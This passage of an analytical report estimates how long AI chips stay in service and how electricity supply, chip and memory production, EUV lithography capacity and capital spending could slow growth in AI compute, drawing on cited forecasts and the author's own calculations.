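The argument about power is stronger, as the replacement example shows. The argument about buyers remains largely untested because 2026 was a year of shortage. Customers take old chips when new ones are sold out for months, but they might not in a glut.

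### The case for long lives

Old chips can compete on cost because they are cheap to rent. Ornn compared the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that uses only a small part of its network for each token. At full use, a million output tokens cost $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. The A100 and H100 results came from different test setups, so the gap between them may be inexact. For an older model that uses its whole network for every token, the B200 was much cheaper, at $0.16 against an estimated $0.28 for the A100.

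Work that doesn't need instant answers, such as overnight agent tasks or large batches of test questions, could keep old chips busy for years, because customers can run it on whichever chip is cheapest. Better software can also make a chip faster after it goes on sale. Ma reported an Alpine Macro estimate that software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. SemiAnalysis found that H100s can still give the best value for some training work.

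Ornn's estimated rent for a five-year A100 contract also suggests that AI chips can stay in use for many years. The A100 design would be more than 11 years old when such a contract ended, though a chip sold in 2022 would be about nine. Ornn did not establish that open-weight models caused the rise in A100 demand, and there are few other market prices to compare with its long-term estimates.

### Service lives for the scenarios

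The evidence supports low, middle and high estimates of service life of four, six and nine years. The skeptics' estimate of two to three years is too short for the whole stock, since nearly all A100s would be out of use by now. Four years is possible if scarce power leads owners to replace working chips or a glut drives down rental prices. Six years is at the top of Epoch AI's range of three to six years for a typical lifespan, but it matches the assumption at Alphabet and CoreWeave and fits the heavy use of A100s in 2026. Nine years allows for chips that run until they wear out, and is somewhat longer than the age of the oldest TPUs that Alpine Macro described.

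Whether chips last four or six years matters more than whether they last six or nine. If a control takes effect at the end of 2026 and chips last four years, every chip installed before the control would be out of use by the end of 2030. If chips last six years, 84% of the compute from those earlier chips would still be running then, assuming the stock had grown 2.5x a year, as in the earlier example. If they last nine years, nearly all of it would.

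Chips would stay in use longer if new ones improved more slowly. When new chips offer more computing power per dollar, competition pushes down the rent on old ones until it no longer covers their running costs. Suppose an A100 rents for $1.38 an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to run, including upkeep. If its rent falls in line with the historical 30% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, the chip will cover its costs for about six more years. If improvement slows to 15% a year, it will cover them for about 11 years, though it may well break before then (own calculation).

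The same is true where power is scarce. If a new chip produced no more per watt than an old one, replacing a working chip would always lose money, because the owner would pay for the new chip and earn the same rent from the same power.

Slower shipments of AI chips would not necessarily keep existing chips in use longer. If shipments slow because factories can't make enough chips, rental prices stay high and owners keep old chips running. If shipments slow because customers want less compute, rental prices fall while electricity and upkeep cost as much as before, and owners may retire old chips sooner.

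## Could electricity supply slow the growth of AI compute?

An electricity shortage would leave some new chips unused until power was available, so old chips would make up a larger share of the compute in use. But it would also give owners a reason to replace old chips with new ones that do more with the same power. Which effect is larger depends on how severe the shortage is and how long it lasts.

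### What a data center needs before it can switch on

A developer can often build a data center in one to two years, but supplying it with power can take much longer. The table lists wait times from *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency.

| Requirement | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers, which change the voltage | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
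| Grid connection | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places |

A developer can wait for all of these at once, so the longest wait matters most. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) gives shorter times for turbines than the IEA does. Small ones take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, and large ones take 36 to 48 months. The IEA's figure reflects a rush in 2025, when buyers reserved turbines early as prices jumped. For permits, Epoch AI quotes an estimate of one to two years to acquire a site and get approval for a large off-grid solar plant.

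Grid connections are slow because the operator first has to check that the lines can carry the extra load. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes the steps. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new project attached, then estimates the cost of any upgrades. If the developer accepts that cost, the operator plans the physical connection and gives a second quote. The developer then signs an agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades. If one project drops out, the operator may have to redo its studies for the projects behind it in the queue.

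The median wait for an American power plant to connect to the grid rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centers wait in a separate queue that works in a similar way.

Many requests in these queues will never become data centers. In Texas, requests from large electricity users, mostly data centers, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers often file requests before they have customers, or file for the same project in several places. The size of the queue is therefore a poor guide to future demand, but the queue still slows down serious projects.

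### Local opposition

Many residents worry about pollution and electricity bills. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reported that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near an xAI data center in Memphis after the company installed gas turbines. The effect on bills is less clear. One market monitor estimated that data centers caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. Yet between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less in states with many data centers than they did nationally.

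In the second quarter of 2025, 20 US projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed, according to figures in the IEA report. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips. At that price, $98 billion would pay for about 2 to 2.5 gigawatts (own calculation), or more if the $98 billion excludes chips. Four such quarters would block or delay 8 to 10 gigawatts, which is large compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts of AI servers that the IEA expects companies to add each year by 2030.

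Opposition has continued since then. Some places have temporarily banned new data centers, and opponents of these bans have sued, claiming they are unconstitutional. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reported in November that voters had just made power harder to get and that large technology companies were turning to their own gas plants. A local ban reduces the world's compute only if developers can't build somewhere else, so the effect of opposition depends on how many places adopt similar limits.

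### What the forecasts measure

Forecasts of data center power are hard to compare because they measure different things. Gigawatts usually describe capacity, the most power that data centers could draw at once, while terawatt-hours describe the electricity they use over a year. One gigawatt used steadily for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in June that data centers worldwide would need 132 gigawatts in 2026 but use 565 terawatt-hours, which is an average of about 64 gigawatts.

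Forecasters also differ in what they count as AI electricity use. For 2025, Gartner estimates 95 terawatt-hours for AI servers and lists cooling separately. The IEA's forecast implies about 150 terawatt-hours for AI-focused data centers, including cooling. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 covers whole facilities, which would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year if every chip sold ran at full power all year.

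Two American research bodies have published independent forecasts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, forecasts that AI capacity will grow 60% to 70% a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), backed by the US Department of Energy, covers all American data centers. These data centers now use about 4.5% of the country's electricity, according to Marshall's *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026).

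| Forecast | What it covers | Starting level | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | All data centers, world | 104 GW in 2025 | 290 GW |
| IEA, central case | All data centers, world | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh |
| IEA, central case | AI-focused data centers, world | About 150 TWh in 2025 | 465 TWh |
| EPRI | AI data centers, world | 10 GW in 2025 | Over 100 GW |
| EPRI | AI data centers, United States | 5 GW in 2025 | Over 50 GW |
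| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | All data centers, share of US electricity | About 4.5% | 11.8% (range 9.5% to 15.3%) |

EPRI and Epoch AI also forecast the power needed to train the largest AI models. In 2025, the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts each. The researchers assumed that training compute would keep growing about 4.2x a year, that hardware would do 33% to 52% more computation per watt each year, and that runs would last 10% to 20% longer each year. More efficient hardware and longer runs reduce the power needed at any one time, so power would grow more slowly than compute, by 2.2x to 2.9x a year. By 2030, the largest run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

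The researchers thought the upper end of the range less likely and did not explicitly allow for limits on power supply. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, according to Ostrovsky, so a run near the top of the range would probably need several linked sites.

Most of these forecasts only weakly test whether the grid can keep up. The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory both start from expected shipments of computing equipment and estimate how much electricity it would use, although the IEA makes some allowance for bottlenecks. Gartner states that grid supply "will be insufficient" for future data center construction but does not estimate how much will go unbuilt. TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* turned this into a warning that expansion could come to a "grinding halt", which goes beyond Gartner's release. Gartner still expects capacity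 to more than double between 2026 and 2030.

Compute could still grow quickly under the slower power forecasts, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the performance per watt of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Measured in H100-equivalents, the improvement from the A100 to the B200 was closer to 25% a year. Multiplying growth in power by these rates gives growth in running compute of about 1.6x to 1.7x a year under the IEA's central case, and 2.0x to 2.4x under EPRI's forecast (own calculation). Growth would therefore slow substantially from 2.5x under the IEA's forecast, but only mildly under EPRI's.

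### The case that power won't be a lasting limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity limits American compute more than anything else. Epoch AI disputes this. American power supply has barely grown for decades, but real electricity prices have also been flat for about 20 years. Prices should have risen if supply had been held back, so this suggests that customers didn't want much more power.

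Epoch AI assumed that American AI data centers would need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and looked for ways to supply it. Two of the largest turbine makers plan to build more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by then, though much of that will go to other countries and other uses. Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 gigawatts over five years, but Epoch AI counts only a fifth of that as useful to data centers because solar power is intermittent.

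Data centers could also use the grid's spare capacity. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoons, so much of their capacity is idle at other times. One study that Epoch AI cites found that the grid could take on about 76 gigawatts of data centers if they cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. Epoch AI warns that this estimate may be too optimistic, and data center companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a version of this arrangement.

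Cost is the strongest part of Epoch AI's argument. In the newest data centers, chips cost about ten times as much as power, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford expensive electricity. The IEA's figures for on-site gas support this. A B200 chip and its share of the building draw about 3 kilowatts. Grid power at $60 a megawatt-hour, the price in some of the cheapest states, would cost 18 cents an hour. On-site gas power at $200 a megawatt-hour, a typical figure if the turbines are unreliable, would cost 60 cents. The extra 42 cents is about 6% of the $6.62 an hour it costs to rent a B200 (own calculation).

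Paying more doesn't always get a data center power sooner, though. The IEA estimates that a 1-gigawatt site relying only on its own gas plant needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, because turbines break down and data centers need power almost without interruption. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a finding that a third of planned American data centers would have their own power, mostly gas. But the IEA used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of such plants and found that three-quarters had not started construction by February 2026. It expects on-site gas to supply only 9 to 20 gigawatts of data center demand worldwide by 2030.

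Some companies have still gotten power quickly by generating it on site. According to Works in Progress, xAI's Memphis data center could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Batteries can cover short gaps in supply, but most run down after a few hours.

Companies can also build abroad. The IEA counts almost 10 gigawatts of planned data centers in the Middle East and more than 6 in Southeast Asia. Many of these projects are at an early stage, and the conflict in the Middle East has added to the risks there. Chips installed abroad still count toward the world's stock, so an electricity shortage in one country slows the growth of AI compute less worldwide than in that country.

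Getting enough power to particular sites on time is a harder problem than meeting the growth in total demand. Arshad reported an insurance broker's finding that data center power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%. Comparing these rates can make the problem look worse than it is, because if data centers use about 4.5% of American electricity, 19% growth in their demand adds less than 1% to the country's total.

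### Has power reduced the number of chips, or only delayed them?

Power shortages have delayed some data centers. Tu reported in October 2026 that the chairman of Delta Electronics, a maker of power equipment, blamed shortages of power and technicians for slower construction in the United States (*Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*). Patrizio reported in July that as much as half of the data center capacity planned for 2026 might come late (*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*).

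So far, the evidence suggests that limited electricity supply has caused delays, with little sign that it has led companies to buy fewer chips. The computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The IEA's satellite tracking found that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, and Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Still, companies might have bought even more chips if power had been plentiful. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that Meta would build bigger AI training clusters if it could get the energy.

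A constant delay in getting power to chips reduces the amount of running compute but not its growth rate. If the stock of chips sold grows 2.5x a year and every chip waits six months for power, running compute is always 63% of the total sold and also grows 2.5x a year. Growth slows only while the delay is getting longer. If the wait rose from three months to nine over a year, running compute would grow 1.6x that year, then return to 2.5x a year once the wait stopped rising (own calculation).

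Epoch AI expects power problems to add months to construction, not years. If that is right, power will cause at most a temporary slowdown. The effect would last longer if waits kept growing or if buyers cut their orders. Very long waits would give buyers good reason to cut orders, because idle chips earn nothing while better ones come on the market.

### What scarce power does to old chips

Suppose companies have 100 units of compute running on H100s when a control takes effect. Over the next year, they buy another 150 units in B200s but find new power for only 50 of them. An H100 uses about 1.5 times as much power as a B200 for the same compute, so retiring one unit of H100s frees enough power for about 1.5 units of B200s. The table shows the outcome for different numbers of H100s replaced (own calculation).

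| Case after one year | Old compute running | New compute running | Old chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough power for every new chip | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| Power shortage, no old chips replaced | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Power shortage, a third of old chips replaced | 66 | 100 | 40% |
| Power shortage, old chips replaced until every new chip runs | 32 | 150 | 18% |

If none of the old chips are replaced, the power shortage raises their share from 40% to 67%. Replacing a third of them cancels that increase, and replacing more brings their share below 40%.

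Owners have a strong incentive to replace old chips when they have already bought new ones that are waiting to be installed, because they can ignore the purchase cost that the earlier replacement rule subtracts. Even at the lower rents of five-year contracts, a B200 would earn about $3.00 an hour per kilowatt of chip power, more than an A100 or an H100 (own calculation, excluding upkeep and the cost of the swap).

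The buildings are a bigger obstacle. AI servers drew 11 times as much power in the same space in 2025 as in 2020, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. Many new servers need liquid cooling, which is difficult and expensive to add to a building designed without it. Long rental contracts would also delay some replacements.

Most of the installed stock would also be too new to be worth replacing right away. If compute has been growing 2.5x a year, only 16% of it is in chips more than two years old. Replacing only those chips in the example would lower the old share from 67% to about 53%, still well above 40%. Many of the younger installed chips would be nearly as efficient as those that don't yet have power.

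A power shortage would therefore probably raise the old chips' share of running compute in the first year or two after a control. If the shortage ended within that time, developers would switch on the waiting chips and the share would fall back. If it lasted longer, replacing old chips would probably start to matter more from about the third year. By then, at the rates of improvement above, new chips would do two to nearly three times as much per watt as chips installed three years earlier, and developers would have had time to build or convert sites for them.

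Scarce power would reduce the old chips' share less worldwide than at the sites where power was scarcest, because some of the chips removed from those sites would move to places with spare power.

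## Could chip production slow the growth of AI compute?

Companies building AI data centers in 2024 and 2025 most often ran short of electricity. In 2026 chips became the tightest limit, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. A factory for advanced chips takes two to four years to build, so a chip shortage can't end quickly. Unlike a power shortage, it also gives owners little reason to switch off old chips, because they can't buy new ones.

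### What determines chip output

Chip factories, called fabs, make many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The computing power of the AI chips they produce in a year is the product of three quantities:

new AI compute = computing power per area of silicon × area of advanced silicon produced × AI's share of that area

Computing power per unit of chip area can keep growing as long as designs improve, and total chip area can keep growing as long as companies build fabs. But AI's share of advanced silicon production can't exceed 100%, so raising it is a one-time gain. Suppose the share rises from 10% to 60% over four years. AI chip output would then grow sixfold, or about 1.57x a year, even if nobody built a new fab. After that, a rising share could multiply output by at most another 1.67x in total. If production of advanced silicon grew 1.2x a year throughout, the silicon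 used for AI would grow about 1.9x a year over those four years, and only 1.2x a year once AI's share stopped rising (own calculation).

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI chips took up at most 3% of two advanced production lines at TSMC in 2023. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Dean expected the area of AI chips to grow 1.65x a year through 2027, then about 1.25x a year as AI ran into the limits of wafer production.

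Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argued that funding would limit growth. A commenter on the post looked further ahead, using the same growth rates as Dean but working from the supply of chips. The commenter noted that AI used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's leading lines and was growing partly by taking up spare capacity. Once that ran out, growth would depend on new fabs. For the years after that, the commenter estimated growth of 1.3x in production and 1.2x in computing power per unit area.

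| Estimate | Computing power per area | Area of AI chips | Growth in yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, through 2027 | 1.35x | 1.65x | 2.2x |
| Dean, after 2027 (if chips keep improving at the same rate) | 1.35x | 1.25x | 1.7x |
| Commenter under Nesov's post, after about 2028 | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.6x |

Nesov reached about the same figure by considering funding, after raising an earlier estimate of 1.4x during the discussion. Nesov and the commenter were both describing a future without transformative advances in AI before 2045, and the commenter worried that 1.3x might be too high to last for decades.

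Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's count of about 20 million. Dean also thought wafers were very unlikely to be the bottleneck before 2028, but TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has since said that wafer supply is the bottleneck.

### Lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that produce it. Each one costs $300 million to $400 million.

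Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects EUV machines to be the tightest limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he worked out how many of these machines AI needs. Filling 1 gigawatt of data centers with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from an older process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which adds up to 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

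One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes roughly 590,000 passes a year. At that rate, it takes about 3.5 machines to supply 1 gigawatt of chips a year. Patel estimated that 250 to 300 machines were in use and expected about 700 by the end of 2030. If all 700 worked on AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year.

ASML now plans to expand faster than Patel expected. ASML (2026) announced with its second-quarter results that it would raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. The last column of the table starts from 275 machines and assumes that none retire (own calculation).

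| Year | Patel's estimate of new machines | ASML's capacity or plan | Machines in use at year-end under ASML's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 70 | About 65 | 340 |
| 2027 | About 80 | About 85 | 425 |
| 2028 | Not given | About 110, if ASML goes ahead | 535 |
| 2030 | Slightly over 100 | Not announced | Not known |

KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reported in September that ASML had nearly sold out of machines for 2027 and was looking for ways to make more than 110 in 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported in October that ASML expected its planned supply to fall short of demand in both years. Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

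ASML's earlier plans are a reason for caution. According to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, the company once wanted capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, well above the 65 it could make in 2026. Weak demand may partly explain the shortfall, since chipmakers cut capital spending in 2023 and 2024. The machines are also hard to make quickly. Each contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, most of them from the German company Carl Zeiss, which has few people trained to make them. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

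Under ASML's plan, the number of its machines in use would grow about 1.25x a year through 2028. If AI's share of their output stayed constant and computing power per unit of chip area grew 1.2x to 1.35x a year, annual production of AI compute would grow 1.5x to 1.7x a year (own calculation). This estimate of what the machines allow is cautious because it leaves out improvements in their speed. ASML is developing more powerful light sources and selling upgrades for machines already in use.

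AI's share could also rise further. The energy data firm Enverus estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. Patel thought there was little capacity left to take from phones and computers, because Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. But he also predicted that phone sales would fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027 as memory became more expensive, which would free some capacity for AI. So some of the one-time gain remains, but getting more of it means outbidding phone and laptop makers.

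### Fabs

Patel thinks fabs are a tighter limit than EUV machines in 2026 and 2027, because chipmakers have nowhere to put more machines. The equipment has to be in a clean room because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built a data center in eight months.

TSMC was using only about 70% of its 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025, but since late 2025 it has run those lines near or above full capacity, partly by postponing maintenance. According to CNAS, Wei said in November 2025 that demand for TSMC's advanced chips was about three times what it could produce. Customers have booked all of its newer 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, as well as a planned fab in Arizona on which construction had not begun by May 2026.

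The shortage follows from decisions chipmakers made several years ago. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off a rush for AI chips. They had recently lost money by expanding during the pandemic, when customers placed the same order with several suppliers and then canceled. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has admitted he is nervous about whether AI demand is real.

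In April 2026, Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. ASML's warning in October makes that look too early, since fabs that can't get enough machines in 2027 and 2028 will have trouble meeting demand then.

### Memory and packaging

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of ordinary memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out faster. Each gigabyte takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which also make memory for phones and computers.

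Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Prices for some types of memory then rose more than 600% in 2025, and the companies started building again. Patel doesn't expect new fabs to make a meaningful difference until late 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

It is unclear how much memory AI can still take from other products. CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most demand for this kind of memory, but Patel said in March 2026 that consumer devices still accounted for more than half. New designs that stack memory cells in many layers would produce much more memory per EUV pass, but manufacturers don't expect to have them until the end of the decade or later.

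After fabs have made the processor and memory, packaging joins them into a single AI chip. Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023, and although TSMC has greatly expanded it since, it can still limit production. A packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million, and Enverus calls packaging the main near-term bottleneck. But packaging is simpler than making the chips and quicker to expand, so it is less likely to limit growth at the end of the decade.

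### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario by Daan Juijn and seven colleagues, predicts a sharp slowdown. It projects that AI data centers worldwide will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts in 2031. Growth falls from 3.4x a year in the past to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because ASML can't make enough EUV machines.

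Europe 2031 checks this total against Patel's estimates. It assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031 and calculates that they could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onward if they made nothing else. A simple version of the calculation gives a similar total. If the number of machines rises steadily from 250 or 300 to 700 over six years, it averages 475 or 500. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they would produce about 810 to 860 gigawatts (own calculation).

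The machines also make chips for phones and computers, and other shortages will hold back production. Europe 2031 therefore halves the range to 390–430 gigawatts. Its exact forecast of 373 gigawatts is just below that range.

About 30 of those 373 gigawatts already existed, so chips made from 2026 onward would have to supply around 343. That would take 39% to 44% of the machines' total output, well above the 30% that Enverus expects AI to use in 2030. If AI used 30% throughout, the world would have only about 265 to 290 gigawatts in 2031. But the figure of 700 machines now looks too low. If ASML's output stayed at 110 a year from 2028, there would be about 865 machines by the end of 2031 (own calculation).

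Enverus forecasts that yearly AI chip production will reach 25 gigawatts in 2030, but this figure probably counts only the power of the chips. Multiplying it by Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 to include the rest of the data center gives about 63 gigawatts. This is close to Patel's estimate that 30% of 700 machines could supply 60 gigawatts a year.

### How the AI Futures Project's forecast changed

Europe 2031 based its forecast on work by the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 predicted 435 gigawatts in 2030. That figure fits poorly with the slowdown Dean described in the same forecast. Dean expected 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027, so reaching 435 three years later would require 1.9x growth a year. If the area of AI chips produced grew only 1.25x a year, new chips would have to draw much more power per unit of area.

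The AI Futures Project has since lowered its forecast to 300 gigawatts in 2030, according to an earlier draft of Europe 2031 from May 2026, which took the figure from work the project had not yet published. Europe 2031 extended that curve by one year to get 373 gigawatts in 2031, so the two forecasts are not independent evidence of a slowdown.

### Converting the forecast to computing power

Europe 2031 gives its growth rates in gigawatts. It links its past and current rates to Epoch AI's data on the power of the chips sold, and its last rate, 1.24x, matches its forecast rise from 300 to 373 gigawatts. The unit matters, since Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because China's chips are less efficient.

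Computing power per watt improves 25% to 40% a year, so 2.2x growth in gigawatts means roughly 2.8x to 3.1x growth in computing power. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that the total stock about tripled in 2025. For 2031, 1.25x growth in gigawatts means 1.6x to 1.75x growth in computing power.

The second conversion is somewhat too high because it applies the newest chips' rate of improvement to the whole stock. When growth is slow, older, less efficient chips make up more of the total. If each year's chips are counted at their own efficiency, and growth in gigawatts falls gradually from 2.2x to 1.25x, computing power would grow by about 1.45x to 1.6x in 2031. Between the end of 2025 and 2031, gigawatts would increase 12-fold and computing power 30- to 45-fold (own calculation).

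The 1.25x in Europe 2031's forecast is also growth in the power of the whole stock of chips, while the 1.25x in Dean's is growth in the area of AI chips produced each year.

### Can high profits speed up production?

AI chips earn so much that their buyers could easily pay for more factories. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dean and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) pointed out that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could cover everything TSMC spent on new capacity in the previous three years. Nvidia earned this using only about 20% of TSMC's capacity. They argued that, with so much profit available, people should not underestimate how far suppliers can expand.

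The cost of EUV machines supports this argument. The 3.5 machines needed to make chips for a gigawatt of AI data centers a year cost about $1.2 billion, while those data centers cost about $50 billion. Even if ASML doubled its prices, data centers would cost only slightly more, especially since each machine lasts for many years.

Suppliers are responding. ASML's sales rose 25% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and in September it began building a second major campus in Eindhoven. If it carries out its plan, its output in 2028 will reach the level Patel expected around 2030. TSMC has committed $165 billion to Arizona, and Micron bought a fab in Taiwan to get clean-room space without waiting for a new building.

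More spending can't raise chip output much in 2027, because the fabs that will open by then are already under construction. Companies that bid more for the available chips mostly take them from one another or from phone makers. Spending decisions made in 2026 will mainly affect output from 2028 onward, which is when Europe 2031 expects growth to slow the most. The 1.25x growth it forecasts for 2031 therefore seems to reflect suppliers' continued caution more than a physical limit.

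Chipmakers could also return to older 7-nanometer production lines, which don't need EUV machines. Dylan Patel thinks this is unlikely but might happen if compute becomes valuable enough. The chips would be slower and use more power. A large AI model would also need more of them, and would lose time moving data between them.

Before 2030, chip production will likely slow the growth of AI compute from its recent 2.5x a year, but the evidence doesn't suggest that growth will fall close to zero. If AI's share of advanced silicon rises slowly, the flow of new compute would probably still grow 1.5x to 1.8x a year.

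### What scarce chips do to old ones

During a chip shortage, chip owners with spare power may be unable to buy new chips at any price, so they keep using old chips that still work.

According to Patel, the price of an H100 depends on whether newer chips are scarce. If Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of them, an H100's price would depend only on how it compared with the newer chips. The rental price of an H100 that cost $2 an hour in 2024 would then fall to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. In a shortage, the price depends instead on what customers can earn with the chip. That amount has risen because newer AI models do more valuable work and some need less computing power to run. Patel had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, which fits the rise in rental prices during 2026.

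CNAS reports that Meta extended the planned life of some of its older data centers because it couldn't get new servers fast enough during the memory shortage. This is better evidence than a longer depreciation schedule alone, because Meta gave a practical reason for keeping the equipment.

A chip shortage slows shipments and keeps old chips in service, and both effects raise the old chips' share. The table compares the two effects for a stock that grew 2.5x a year before a control (own calculation).

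| Growth in shipments after the control | Service life | Pre-control share after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 6 years | 16% | 2% |
| 1.6x a year | 4 years | 25% | 0% |
| 1.6x a year | 6 years | 28% | 9% |

In the first two years, slower shipments account for most of the increase. Longer service lives matter more after four years, when chips that last only four years would all be gone.

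This protection for old chips could end suddenly. Memory makers have often built too much capacity in response to high prices, and many of the new fabs will open around the same time. If they bring a glut of new chips in 2028 or 2029, rents will fall, and owners may retire many of the chips that the shortage had kept running.

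## Could capital or weak returns slow the growth of AI compute?

The amount of new compute that companies add each year depends on how much they spend and on price-performance, the computing power each dollar buys. If price-performance keeps improving by about 30% a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the historical rate, then:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × 1.3

Most of the money comes from the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud and internet services: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. That is growth of 1.87x, so new compute should grow about 2.4x, close to the 2.5x trend in chip sales.

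Spending would have to rise 1.92x a year to keep new compute growing 2.5x a year. At that rate, the hyperscalers would spend $2.9 trillion in 2028 and $10.6 trillion in 2030, which is close to a tenth of the world's current economic output (own calculation). Spending growth therefore has to slow within a few years unless AI greatly enlarges the economy. It is harder to predict exactly when spending growth will slow and by how much.

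### Nesov's argument about budgets

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov worked out the cost of the largest AI training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system, or growth of 3.55x a year.

This growth came partly from better chips and partly from bigger budgets. A system with 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov expected Abilene to cost $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of about 2.35x a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion was barely plausible and $770 billion probably impossible unless AI had become much more capable by then. Once budgets stopped rising, training systems would grow only as fast as price-performance,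 which Nesov put at 1.4x a year.

Costs now look higher. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, like the IEA, puts a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion in debt financing for a little over 1 gigawatt of Google's chips for Anthropic, and lent another $15.2 billion for data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Per gigawatt, the two amounts add up to about $45 billion. The last column of the table starts from a 1-gigawatt system at that price and keeps Nesov's growth rate (own calculation).

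| Year | Cost of a leading training system, Nesov | Cost at 2026 prices per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $22–28 billion | $45 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion | $250 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion | $1.4 trillion |

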